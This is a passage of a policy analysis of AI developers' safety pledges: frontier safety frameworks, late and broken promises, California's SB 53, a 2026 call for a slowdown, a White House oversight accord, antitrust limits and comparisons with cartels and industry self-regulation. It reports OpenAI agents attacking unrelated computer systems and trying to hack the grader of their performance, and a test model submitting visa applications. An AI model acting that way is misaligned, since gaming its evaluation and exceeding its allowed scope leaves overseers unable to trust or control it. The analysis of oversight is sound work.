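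Suppose two companies follow a rule like Anthropic's. Each plans safeguards at level 5 whatever happens, and promises level 8 if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are at 8. This is the assurance game again, because if both are at 8 they must stay there, but if both are at 5 they can stay there without breaking their promises. Anthropic's promise to be careful when it is clearly ahead helps a little, since it would then have to move first, but in a close race neither company has to.

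Both clauses also require each company to judge its rivals' conduct. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which of its scenarios applies. Similarly, a political party that finds its posters on the ground may not know whether its rival tore them down. A company with a product to launch also has an interest in concluding that its rivals have been careless.

The retreat explanation seems stronger so far, because the new terms have mainly freed companies from obligations. The best evidence of companies copying each other's safeguards comes from when their promises were unconditional. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that it developed better filters against questions about weapons to comply with its own rules. Anthropic is praising its own policy here, but the claim about the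 filters is specific and plausible. If it is right, the old policy was effective for a time, though it didn't last. The reciprocity explanation would gain support if a company tightened its safeguards because a rival had done so, and cited its clause as the reason.

### Late, missing, reworded and broken promises

A missed deadline and a breached threshold call for different remedies, though complaints about AI companies often treat them as the same kind of failure. The record contains clear examples of both.

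xAI was *late*. In February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and the more complete version followed on 20 August, six months after the date it had set itself. A late framework matters most if the company releases powerful models while it is still writing the rules for them.

Mistral still hadn't published a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

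On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a commitment in its security standard for more dangerous models, which it began applying later that month. The standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that ordinary users getting round the safeguards posed a bigger risk, which may be correct. It recorded the change in a public log, which is how outsiders know about it.

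xAI also provides the clearest example of a *broken* promise. Its August 2025 framework set a numerical limit: it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for writing software. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

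A case is harder to classify when the company says it complied. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

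The Preparedness Framework partly supports both sides. The rule calls for a misalignment report if a model has High capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity, and it doesn't mention autonomy as a condition. But OpenAI placed the rule in a table, beside the entry for long-range autonomy and under the heading "Potential response". The critics, who included Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, seem to have the better reading, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the question before the release.

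Google had a similar dispute that month. It had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, then added that it had run further evaluations before the launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety report. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this model. If so, and if Google did run the further evaluations, it told the public about them a week late, which is much less serious than skipping them.

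An independent reviewer with access to the test records could probably have resolved Google's case quickly. OpenAI's case needed someone with authority to interpret the text, as the courts interpreted South Africa's electoral code. Mistral's case needs neither, because anyone can see that a document doesn't exist.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Legislators have begun to turn these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same provisions.

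The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires somewhat more of the companies that sign it. They must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, explain how these guide their decisions, and leave a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or a safeguard fails. A company can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

South Africa's parties must obey a code that parliament wrote, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave most of the content of safety frameworks to the companies, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements.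 OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. The Future of Life Institute describes it a little more favorably, noting that the company links its capability thresholds to arguments it must make about safety. The legal document also covers smaller disasters, with a threshold of 50 deaths, while the voluntary policy covers threats to human survival or global stability. Still, Anthropic could probably weaken the voluntary policy again without breaking the law, as long as it followed the legal document.

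People who agree that companies shouldn't grade themselves disagree about who should write the standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53 may benefit from prescribing so little, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify the best safeguards. Gallagher agrees about legislators, but argues that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. The suggested alternative would require an expert body that doesn't exist for AI. As in accounting, that body would write the standards, a government regulator would supervise it, and auditors would check each company against the standards.

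The penalties under SB 53 are small, at up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher wrote. If a company of that size skipped a required test to launch a model a week early, and this raised its revenue for the week by 5 per cent, it would gain about $19 million. Even if the state were certain to discover the breach, the fine would be far too small to deter the company. A ruling might also harm the company's reputation or make customers and insurers nervous, and these effects could matter more than the fine.

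The laws have seen too little enforcement to judge them by it. A few months after SB 53 took effect, Gallagher concluded that no one was making the companies follow their own rules. The strongest government action against a released model in the first half of 2026 used export controls rather than these laws, and it didn't depend on whether the developer had kept its promises. In June, days after Anthropic released its new model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

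## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared on the morning of Saturday 12 September. By that evening, leaders of three rival developers had publicly agreed with him.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire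 internet.

He had seen little point in earlier proposals for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

### Support for a slowdown and promises to act

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the four statements, which were all made within nine hours. The last column below lists what each company promised to do whether or not its rivals did the same.

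| Time (US Eastern) | Speaker | Statement | Promise to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 a.m.** | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Outside evaluators inside the company, starting now |
| **11 a.m.** | Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None reported |
| **12.30 p.m.** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators, following Anthropic; no stock market listing in 2026 |
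| **7 p.m.** | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward", but the details "need working through" | None reported |

The last column contains no promise to slow down. Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The second step, coordination among developers in democratic countries, would include limits on the speed of progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm it, not that they halt training or technical progress.

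A company can agree that everyone should slow down without giving anything up. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and less than four months later he announced xAI. Altman, however, gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money by ruling out a public listing for OpenAI. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, though a company can have other reasons to put off a listing.

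The promise about evaluators is more specific. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

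Evaluators with this kind of access could shorten the time a breach stays hidden, which in theory makes a pledge much easier to sustain. But they can only check promises a company has made, so they can't establish that it is going too fast if it hasn't said how fast it will go.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies, or an election-season trick. The suspicion is reasonable, since politicians were competing to look tough on AI seven weeks before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. But the test is too harsh, because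 in an assurance game a player who sincerely wants everyone to hold back will still refuse to do it alone.

China also limits the plan, because Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. If that lead is eight months, US companies could delay by a total of eight months before their Chinese rivals caught up. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so unless the lead is at least that long, he also needs the third step. He thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects an agreement to test models before release to be harder to reach, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to be harder still.

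*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of recursive self-improvement, so that AI doesn't take over its own development completely, and pace frontier development more generally. He said Anthropic had taken "first steps" towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. That goes further than September's promise, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to steps it has yet to formalise. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

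### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. One of the oldest examples is an agreement to produce less, like that of Green and Porter's cartels. Customers may see little difference between such an agreement and a joint slowdown.

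Suppose four companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and compete by releasing a better model every two months. They then agree to release one every four months. A subscriber still pays $240 a year but gets three upgrades instead of six, and no company loses customers to a faster rival. The companies may have agreed to this purely for safety, but the subscriber is worse off in the way antitrust law is meant to prevent.

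A good motive may not help much in court. Judges treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but the benefits that count are mainly benefits to competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety.

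The law applies to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model faces little legal risk. Competitors can also generally join in asking the government for a new rule. The harder case falls between these two, when one leader calls for a slowdown and three others say publicly that they agree.

Four public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, but antitrust law is still an obstacle to restraint pledges between companies. To make such a pledge, a company has to tell its rivals that it would hold back if they did, and a plaintiff's lawyer will interpret that as an offer to collude.

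Amodei wrote that the legally difficult forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. These positions mostly concern different measures. Altman is right about Amodei's first step, because a company can let in evaluators or run more tests without anyone's permission. Amodei's second step, a shared limit on speed, is an agreement between competitors, so he has good reason to want the government's support for it.

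For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress shouldn't create an antitrust exemption but that the enforcement agencies should offer guidance. One expert warned of the "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the existing rules were enough and that a standard-setting organisation could work within them. A third, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to trade competition for safety, and therefore wanted guidance. At least one expert was open to an exemption.

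The guidance they have in mind includes business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would make a government challenge less likely but wouldn't stop private customers from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could block those lawsuits, but it could also protect a cartel with a respectable excuse, which several of the experts seem to regard as the greater danger.

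### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Amodei and Musk for their companies. Altman and Hassabis had both endorsed the essay, but colleagues signed the accord in their place.

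Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
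3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

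Banks use similar layers of risk control, which address the real problem of companies ignoring warnings from their staff. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. A checking team that reports to independent directors gives employees another way to raise concerns if an executive overrules them. It would help most if the directors were prepared to delay a launch.

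The accord does not limit the pace of development, although most of the participating companies had just endorsed a limit in principle. It also sets no threshold at which a company must hold back a model. The nearest requirement is the duty to fix identified problems, but a company could release a model first and fix it afterwards. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, and President Trump conceded that no court will enforce them when he called them "morally binding".

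Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because an external auditor could satisfy the third layer by visiting once a year and reading documents, without an office or a company laptop. The companies also choose their auditors, so they can replace any they find too strict.

The accord leaves out major American competitors as well as foreign ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which both run very large computing businesses and develop their own models, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer.

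### Supporters and critics

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, saying "this is a start". Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict. If he were right, the companies would hardly need a pledge, because each would take every useful precaution out of self-interest.

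In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified support. He calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. A voluntary system of audits is an attractive alternative for someone who thinks a statute would be slow, clumsy or quickly out of date, and companies can change it without waiting for Congress.

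Basu was less impressed and summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. His last point is the most damaging to the accord, which doesn't change what a company gains by releasing a model before its rivals. The accord may add some risk of embarrassment if an auditor complains and the public hears about it.

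Trump cast doubt on the accord's external audits when he told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. As Duball points out, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a greater risk of punishment from the FTC than under the accord.

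Private lawsuits may also impose costs that the accord doesn't. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, based partly on a California law against computer fraud. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale. These claims concern harm that models do, so they could make companies more careful whether or not they had signed anything. But courts usually act after the damage, and fear of lawsuits won't make every company take the same precautions at the same time.

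### The first deadlines

For two months the four commitments had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
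|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company gives details |
| **31 December 2026** | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
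| **31 January 2027** | Independent board committee meets to check compliance (an aim only) | Partly, but missing an aim isn't clearly a breach |

Deadlines make the accord much easier to judge. If a signatory has announced no roadmap by New Year's Day, everyone can see that it missed the deadline, just as they could see which companies hadn't published the frameworks they promised at Seoul. The deadlines are still voluntary, and the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as "nonbinding".

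Nobody set a date for completing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor on 31 December could keep its promise without receiving any findings in 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for minimum standards, which could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter. But these are internal standards, and if each company writes its own, an auditor may end up certifying that a company has met very weak ones.

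None of the deadlines had passed when Stan's report appeared on 6 December, so it was too early to say whether anyone would meet them.

### Whether a new release would break a promise

A signatory could have released a new model the day after the accord without breaking any promise made in September. Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slowdown but didn't commit their companies to a particular pace, and the accord doesn't set one either. Until the first deadlines pass, even releasing a model without the four layers in place would be hard to call a breach. Before February 2027, a release is more likely to break a promise in the company's own safety framework than one in the accord. After that, breaches of the accord should be easier to establish, because each signatory should have minimum standards for its controls.

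Release dates are also weak evidence about whether anyone has slowed down. If a company needs four months to test and prepare a model after training it, a model that came out in November finished training in July, before Amodei wrote his essay. A developer could be slowing its most advanced research while it releases models it has already built. It could also be releasing fewer models while its internal research speeds up, the situation that worries Amodei most. Outsiders could tell which was happening only if evaluators with access to the training runs were free to describe what they saw.

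### The Dumfries House Principles

Several of the same companies helped write another set of promises in Britain. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises private conferences on international affairs, then ran confidential discussions and published the resulting promises on 4 December.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises the principles: AI should serve people and the environment, humans should remain accountable, society should share the benefits and burdens fairly, and developers should show "prudence at the frontier". The foundation says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential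 decisions.

These principles are hardly a restraint pledge, because it is difficult to name a tactic that a company would have to give up. "Prudence at the frontier" need not mean a slower pace, since a company that releases a model every two weeks can call itself prudent if it tests each one. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", but he gave no figure for that pace.

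Reports differ on whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists ten principles and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation mentions no signatures, but lists participants from those companies and Amazon among the contributors to the text. Contributing to a text is a weaker commitment than signing it, so Microsoft and Amazon may have committed to less here than they would have under the accord.

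## How far the evidence from parties carries over to AI developers

Political parties have made restraint pledges since at least 1960, and AI developers only since 2023. How far the parties' record applies to AI developers depends on how similar the two kinds of competition are. The table compares them on seven conditions that seem to affect whether a pledge holds.

| Condition | Parties in an election | Frontier AI developers |
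|---|---|---|
| **Number of rivals** | A few serious parties, but thousands of activists | A handful of leading US companies, plus others abroad |
| **Repeated contests** | A fixed polling day, then another election some years later | A new contest with every model and no agreed end |
| **Visibility of breaches** | High for violence and advertising, low for who gave the order | High for releases, low for training, testing and security |
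| **Clarity of the promise** | Clear on weapons and money, vague on tone | Clear on documents and deadlines, vague on how safe is safe enough |
| **Who can punish** | Voters, rivals, courts and election authorities | Customers, investors, courts and governments, but hardly ever rivals |
| **Strong outsiders** | Sometimes, as with the AfD in Germany | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers and many open-weight developers |
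| **Gain from one breach** | Usually small, but large in a close race | Usually a few weeks' sales, but possibly a lasting lead |

### Where developers have the advantage

Restraint is easier with fewer rivals. Suppose several companies share a market equally, and one that breaks the pledge takes the whole market for one round, after which no company makes a profit. Restraint then holds only if δ, the weight each company puts on next round's payoff, is at least 0.5 with two companies, 0.83 with six and 0.94 with sixteen. By this measure, restraint is easier for the six signatories of the White House accord than for the sixteen at Seoul, but harder than it was for Brown and Warren in Massachusetts.

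Developers also have no equivalent of polling day. They release models every few weeks or months and nobody knows which release will be the last, so they have no obvious final round in which to cheat. Some of their leaders also stay in place much longer than most party leaders. Amodei and Zuckerberg, for example, still run companies they helped found. The person who makes a promise will therefore often be the one who has to keep it.

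AI developers' biggest advantage over parties in keeping a pledge may be their control over staff. In Ghana, party leaders signed codes that young men in distant constituencies then ignored. A chief executive can order engineers to stop training a model and dismiss anyone who refuses.

AI companies' own agents are probably their closest equivalent to a party's unruly supporters. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case before the government's AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But a company builds its agents and can switch them off, so it has less excuse for their behavior than a party leader has when supporters start a fight.

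Developers also have a selfish reason to want their rivals to be careful. Barnett and King (2008) studied a similar problem in the chemical industry, where firms share a reputation, so an accident at one makes the public suspicious of them all. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that if the whole industry bears the harm from one firm's failure, that firm has less reason to prevent it.

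### Where developers are worse off

A party that breaks a code usually hurts a rival, and the rival complains. Brown and Warren could each rely on the other's campaign for much of the monitoring. If an AI company skips a safety test, its rivals lose some sales to a product that came out early, but they probably won't know why it did. The people at risk are members of the public, who know even less. An AI pledge therefore needs someone whose job is to look for breaches.

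Retaliation is also less useful to AI developers than to parties. A party whose posters are torn down can tear down its rival's, and the damage stops there. If OpenAI skipped a test and Anthropic retaliated by skipping one too, the public would face two untested models. The more sincerely a developer believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, the less credible its threat to respond in kind. A developer could instead criticise the defector publicly, but customers mostly choose a model for its price and abilities. Voters can punish a party on a known election date without giving up a better product.

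The meaning of a promise also changes faster in AI. A rule against beating up opponents means the same today as it did in 1999, but a promise tied to a test, such as one of Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, can be clear when the company signs it and nearly useless two years later.

The most uncertain condition is how much a company gains from one breach. If a company releases a model three weeks early, it normally gains three weeks of extra sales, and rivals have so far tended to catch up with each leading model within months. But some developers expect AI to take over much of the work of building better AI. If that happens, the company that gets there first might pull so far ahead that no rival could retaliate. A company would be tempted to break its pledge if it thought this was likely enough, or suspected that a rival did.

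### Outsiders at home and abroad

How much it matters that a company hasn't signed depends on what the signatories give up. If a signatory with annual revenue of $20 billion spends $20 million on audits, it gives up 0.1 per cent of its revenue and is unlikely to lose customers as a result. Delaying every model by six months would be a much bigger sacrifice, because customers could move to any outsider that caught up in the meantime. German parties faced a similar choice when the AfD stayed outside their agreements.

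Microsoft and Amazon should be the easiest outsiders to bring into the accord. They signed the promises of 2023 and 2024 and attended the White House event in September without signing the accord (Stan 2026, *'This is a start'*). They operate under the same American laws as the signatories and sell to many of the same businesses, and those customers could demand an outside audit as a condition of purchase.

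Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are unlikely to sign a White House document. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments, which Britain and South Korea brokered, so a different host may help persuade them. But Zhipu failed to publish the framework it had promised, and American companies would find it even harder to check a laboratory in Beijing than one in San Francisco. Governments would probably have to negotiate any serious limit. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, includes dialogue with China among his priorities for the task force (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

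Nguyen's priorities also include the security of open-weight models, which raise a problem that has no close equivalent among parties. Anyone can download and run these models because their developers publish the weights. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards. If the signatories hold back a model that is good at breaking into computers, and an outsider publishes the weights of an equally capable one six months later, their restraint has delayed public access to that capability by six months. The delay could still be very valuable if software companies use it to fix their products.

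Releasing open weights doesn't make a company an outsider, however. Meta and Nvidia have both done so and both signed the accord.

### Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and cartels

Companies in other industries have also made restraint pledges, some of which resemble the AI developers' promises more closely than party codes do. The US chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Party codes also tend to appear where there is already trouble.

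The chemical trade association's programme required members to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to carry out certain tasks and employ certain specialists, but let each firm decide how much pollution to cut. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it hadn't expelled anyone when researchers studied the results.

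*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known study of the programme. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions they had to report to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Adjusting for size matters because the programme's 130 to 160 members were mostly large firms, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

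Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the self-regulation program. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members, and concluded that it is hard to keep self-regulation effective without explicit penalties. They suggest that a pledge can hide careless firms. If careful and careless firms are both members, the public finds it harder to tell which ones need watching.

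Emissions are only part of safety, and the study wouldn't have picked up better preparation for accidents. It could also have missed some of the programme's benefits if members taught their suppliers and customers to pollute less, as they were supposed to under the codes. But the comparison with non-members was essential, because someone who looked only at members would have credited the programme with an improvement that was happening anyway. Chemical firms in general were becoming cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

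The industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later saw signs that changes to the programme had worked. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This carries some weight because he had earlier found no benefit. He also reports that the programme raised chemical firms' share prices by easing public worry. Firms could gain in this way even if their plants were no safer, which gives them a reason to join and do little.

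US nuclear operators created a stricter system. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends teams, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. It doesn't publish its ratings, but it shares them with the chief executives of the other operators, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs this system with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox write that, by the time of their study, INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown.

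Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. We can't tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. The industry also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere might have closed plants everywhere, which is why Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Most utilities also had local monopolies then, so a plant that shut down for repairs lost money but didn't lose customers to a less careful operator, whereas customers of AI companies can switch in minutes.

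The closest business comparison to a pledge to slow down is a cartel. Cartels aim to enrich their members at customers' expense, but their members face the same problem of holding each other to a promise that no court will enforce. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed statistical studies of many cartels and detailed histories of individual ones. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades.

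Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating destroyed some cartels, but that new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger threats. Cartels that could renegotiate their terms were more likely to survive. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) followed 81 international cartels convicted of price-fixing and estimated what made a cartel more likely to end in a given year. Cartels were less likely to collapse from within if they had a scheme for members that sold too much to compensate the others, and more likely to collapse from within if they retaliated against suspected cheats.

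Retaliation may have resulted from a cartel's troubles rather than caused them. The 2011 sample also includes only cartels that were caught, and those that were never caught may have lasted longer or failed sooner. The results are still a useful warning for AI developers, who tend to worry about secret defection. The AI market changes much faster than the vitamin and chemical markets where many cartels operated, so a pledge to limit the pace of AI development may be more likely to fail because an outsider catches up or because the pledge's terms no longer fit the technology.

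### The accord on the seven conditions

| Condition | What the White House accord provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of rivals** | Six signatories, one of which mainly supplies chips to the others | Good |
| **Repeated contests** | Regular meetings and no end date | Good |
| **Visibility of breaches** | A public roadmap, but no duty to publish audits | Poor |
| **Clarity of the promise** | Clear on which teams and committees must exist, silent on how safe a model must be | Mixed |
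| **Who can punish** | No penalty and no court, only embarrassment or government displeasure | Poor |
| **Strong outsiders** | Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer | Poor, though this matters little while the terms are cheap |
| **Gain from one breach** | Small for a late audit, possibly huge for ignoring what it finds | Mixed |

Like the early version of Responsible Care, the accord specifies which staff and procedures companies must have but lets the companies decide what those must achieve. If the reports that Stan cites are right, Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself. That doesn't make the terms bad, but it increases the suspicion that the companies promised only what they were already willing to do. The requirement for external auditors is an improvement on the chemical industry's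 first attempt.

Visibility may improve, because the task force is building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of hacks, security breaches and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In October its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports. These reports would help the government, but rivals also need to see the evidence if they are to trust each other. Companies have good reasons not to share details of a security flaw with competitors.

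The warning is weaker because the task force cannot fine anyone. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and its first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. That meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, in which the task force is supposed to settle how the government should handle AI. A company might still obey the task force because the government has other powers, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5. But if officials can use these powers whether or not a company has kept the accord, the powers give the company little extra reason to keep it.

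### What a deposit would cost

The signatories could add a penalty themselves. For example, each company could put money into an account and forfeit it if the company releases a frontier model without an external audit. Brown could have refused to pay his penalty in Massachusetts, but a company couldn't refuse to pay a penalty taken from money it had already deposited.

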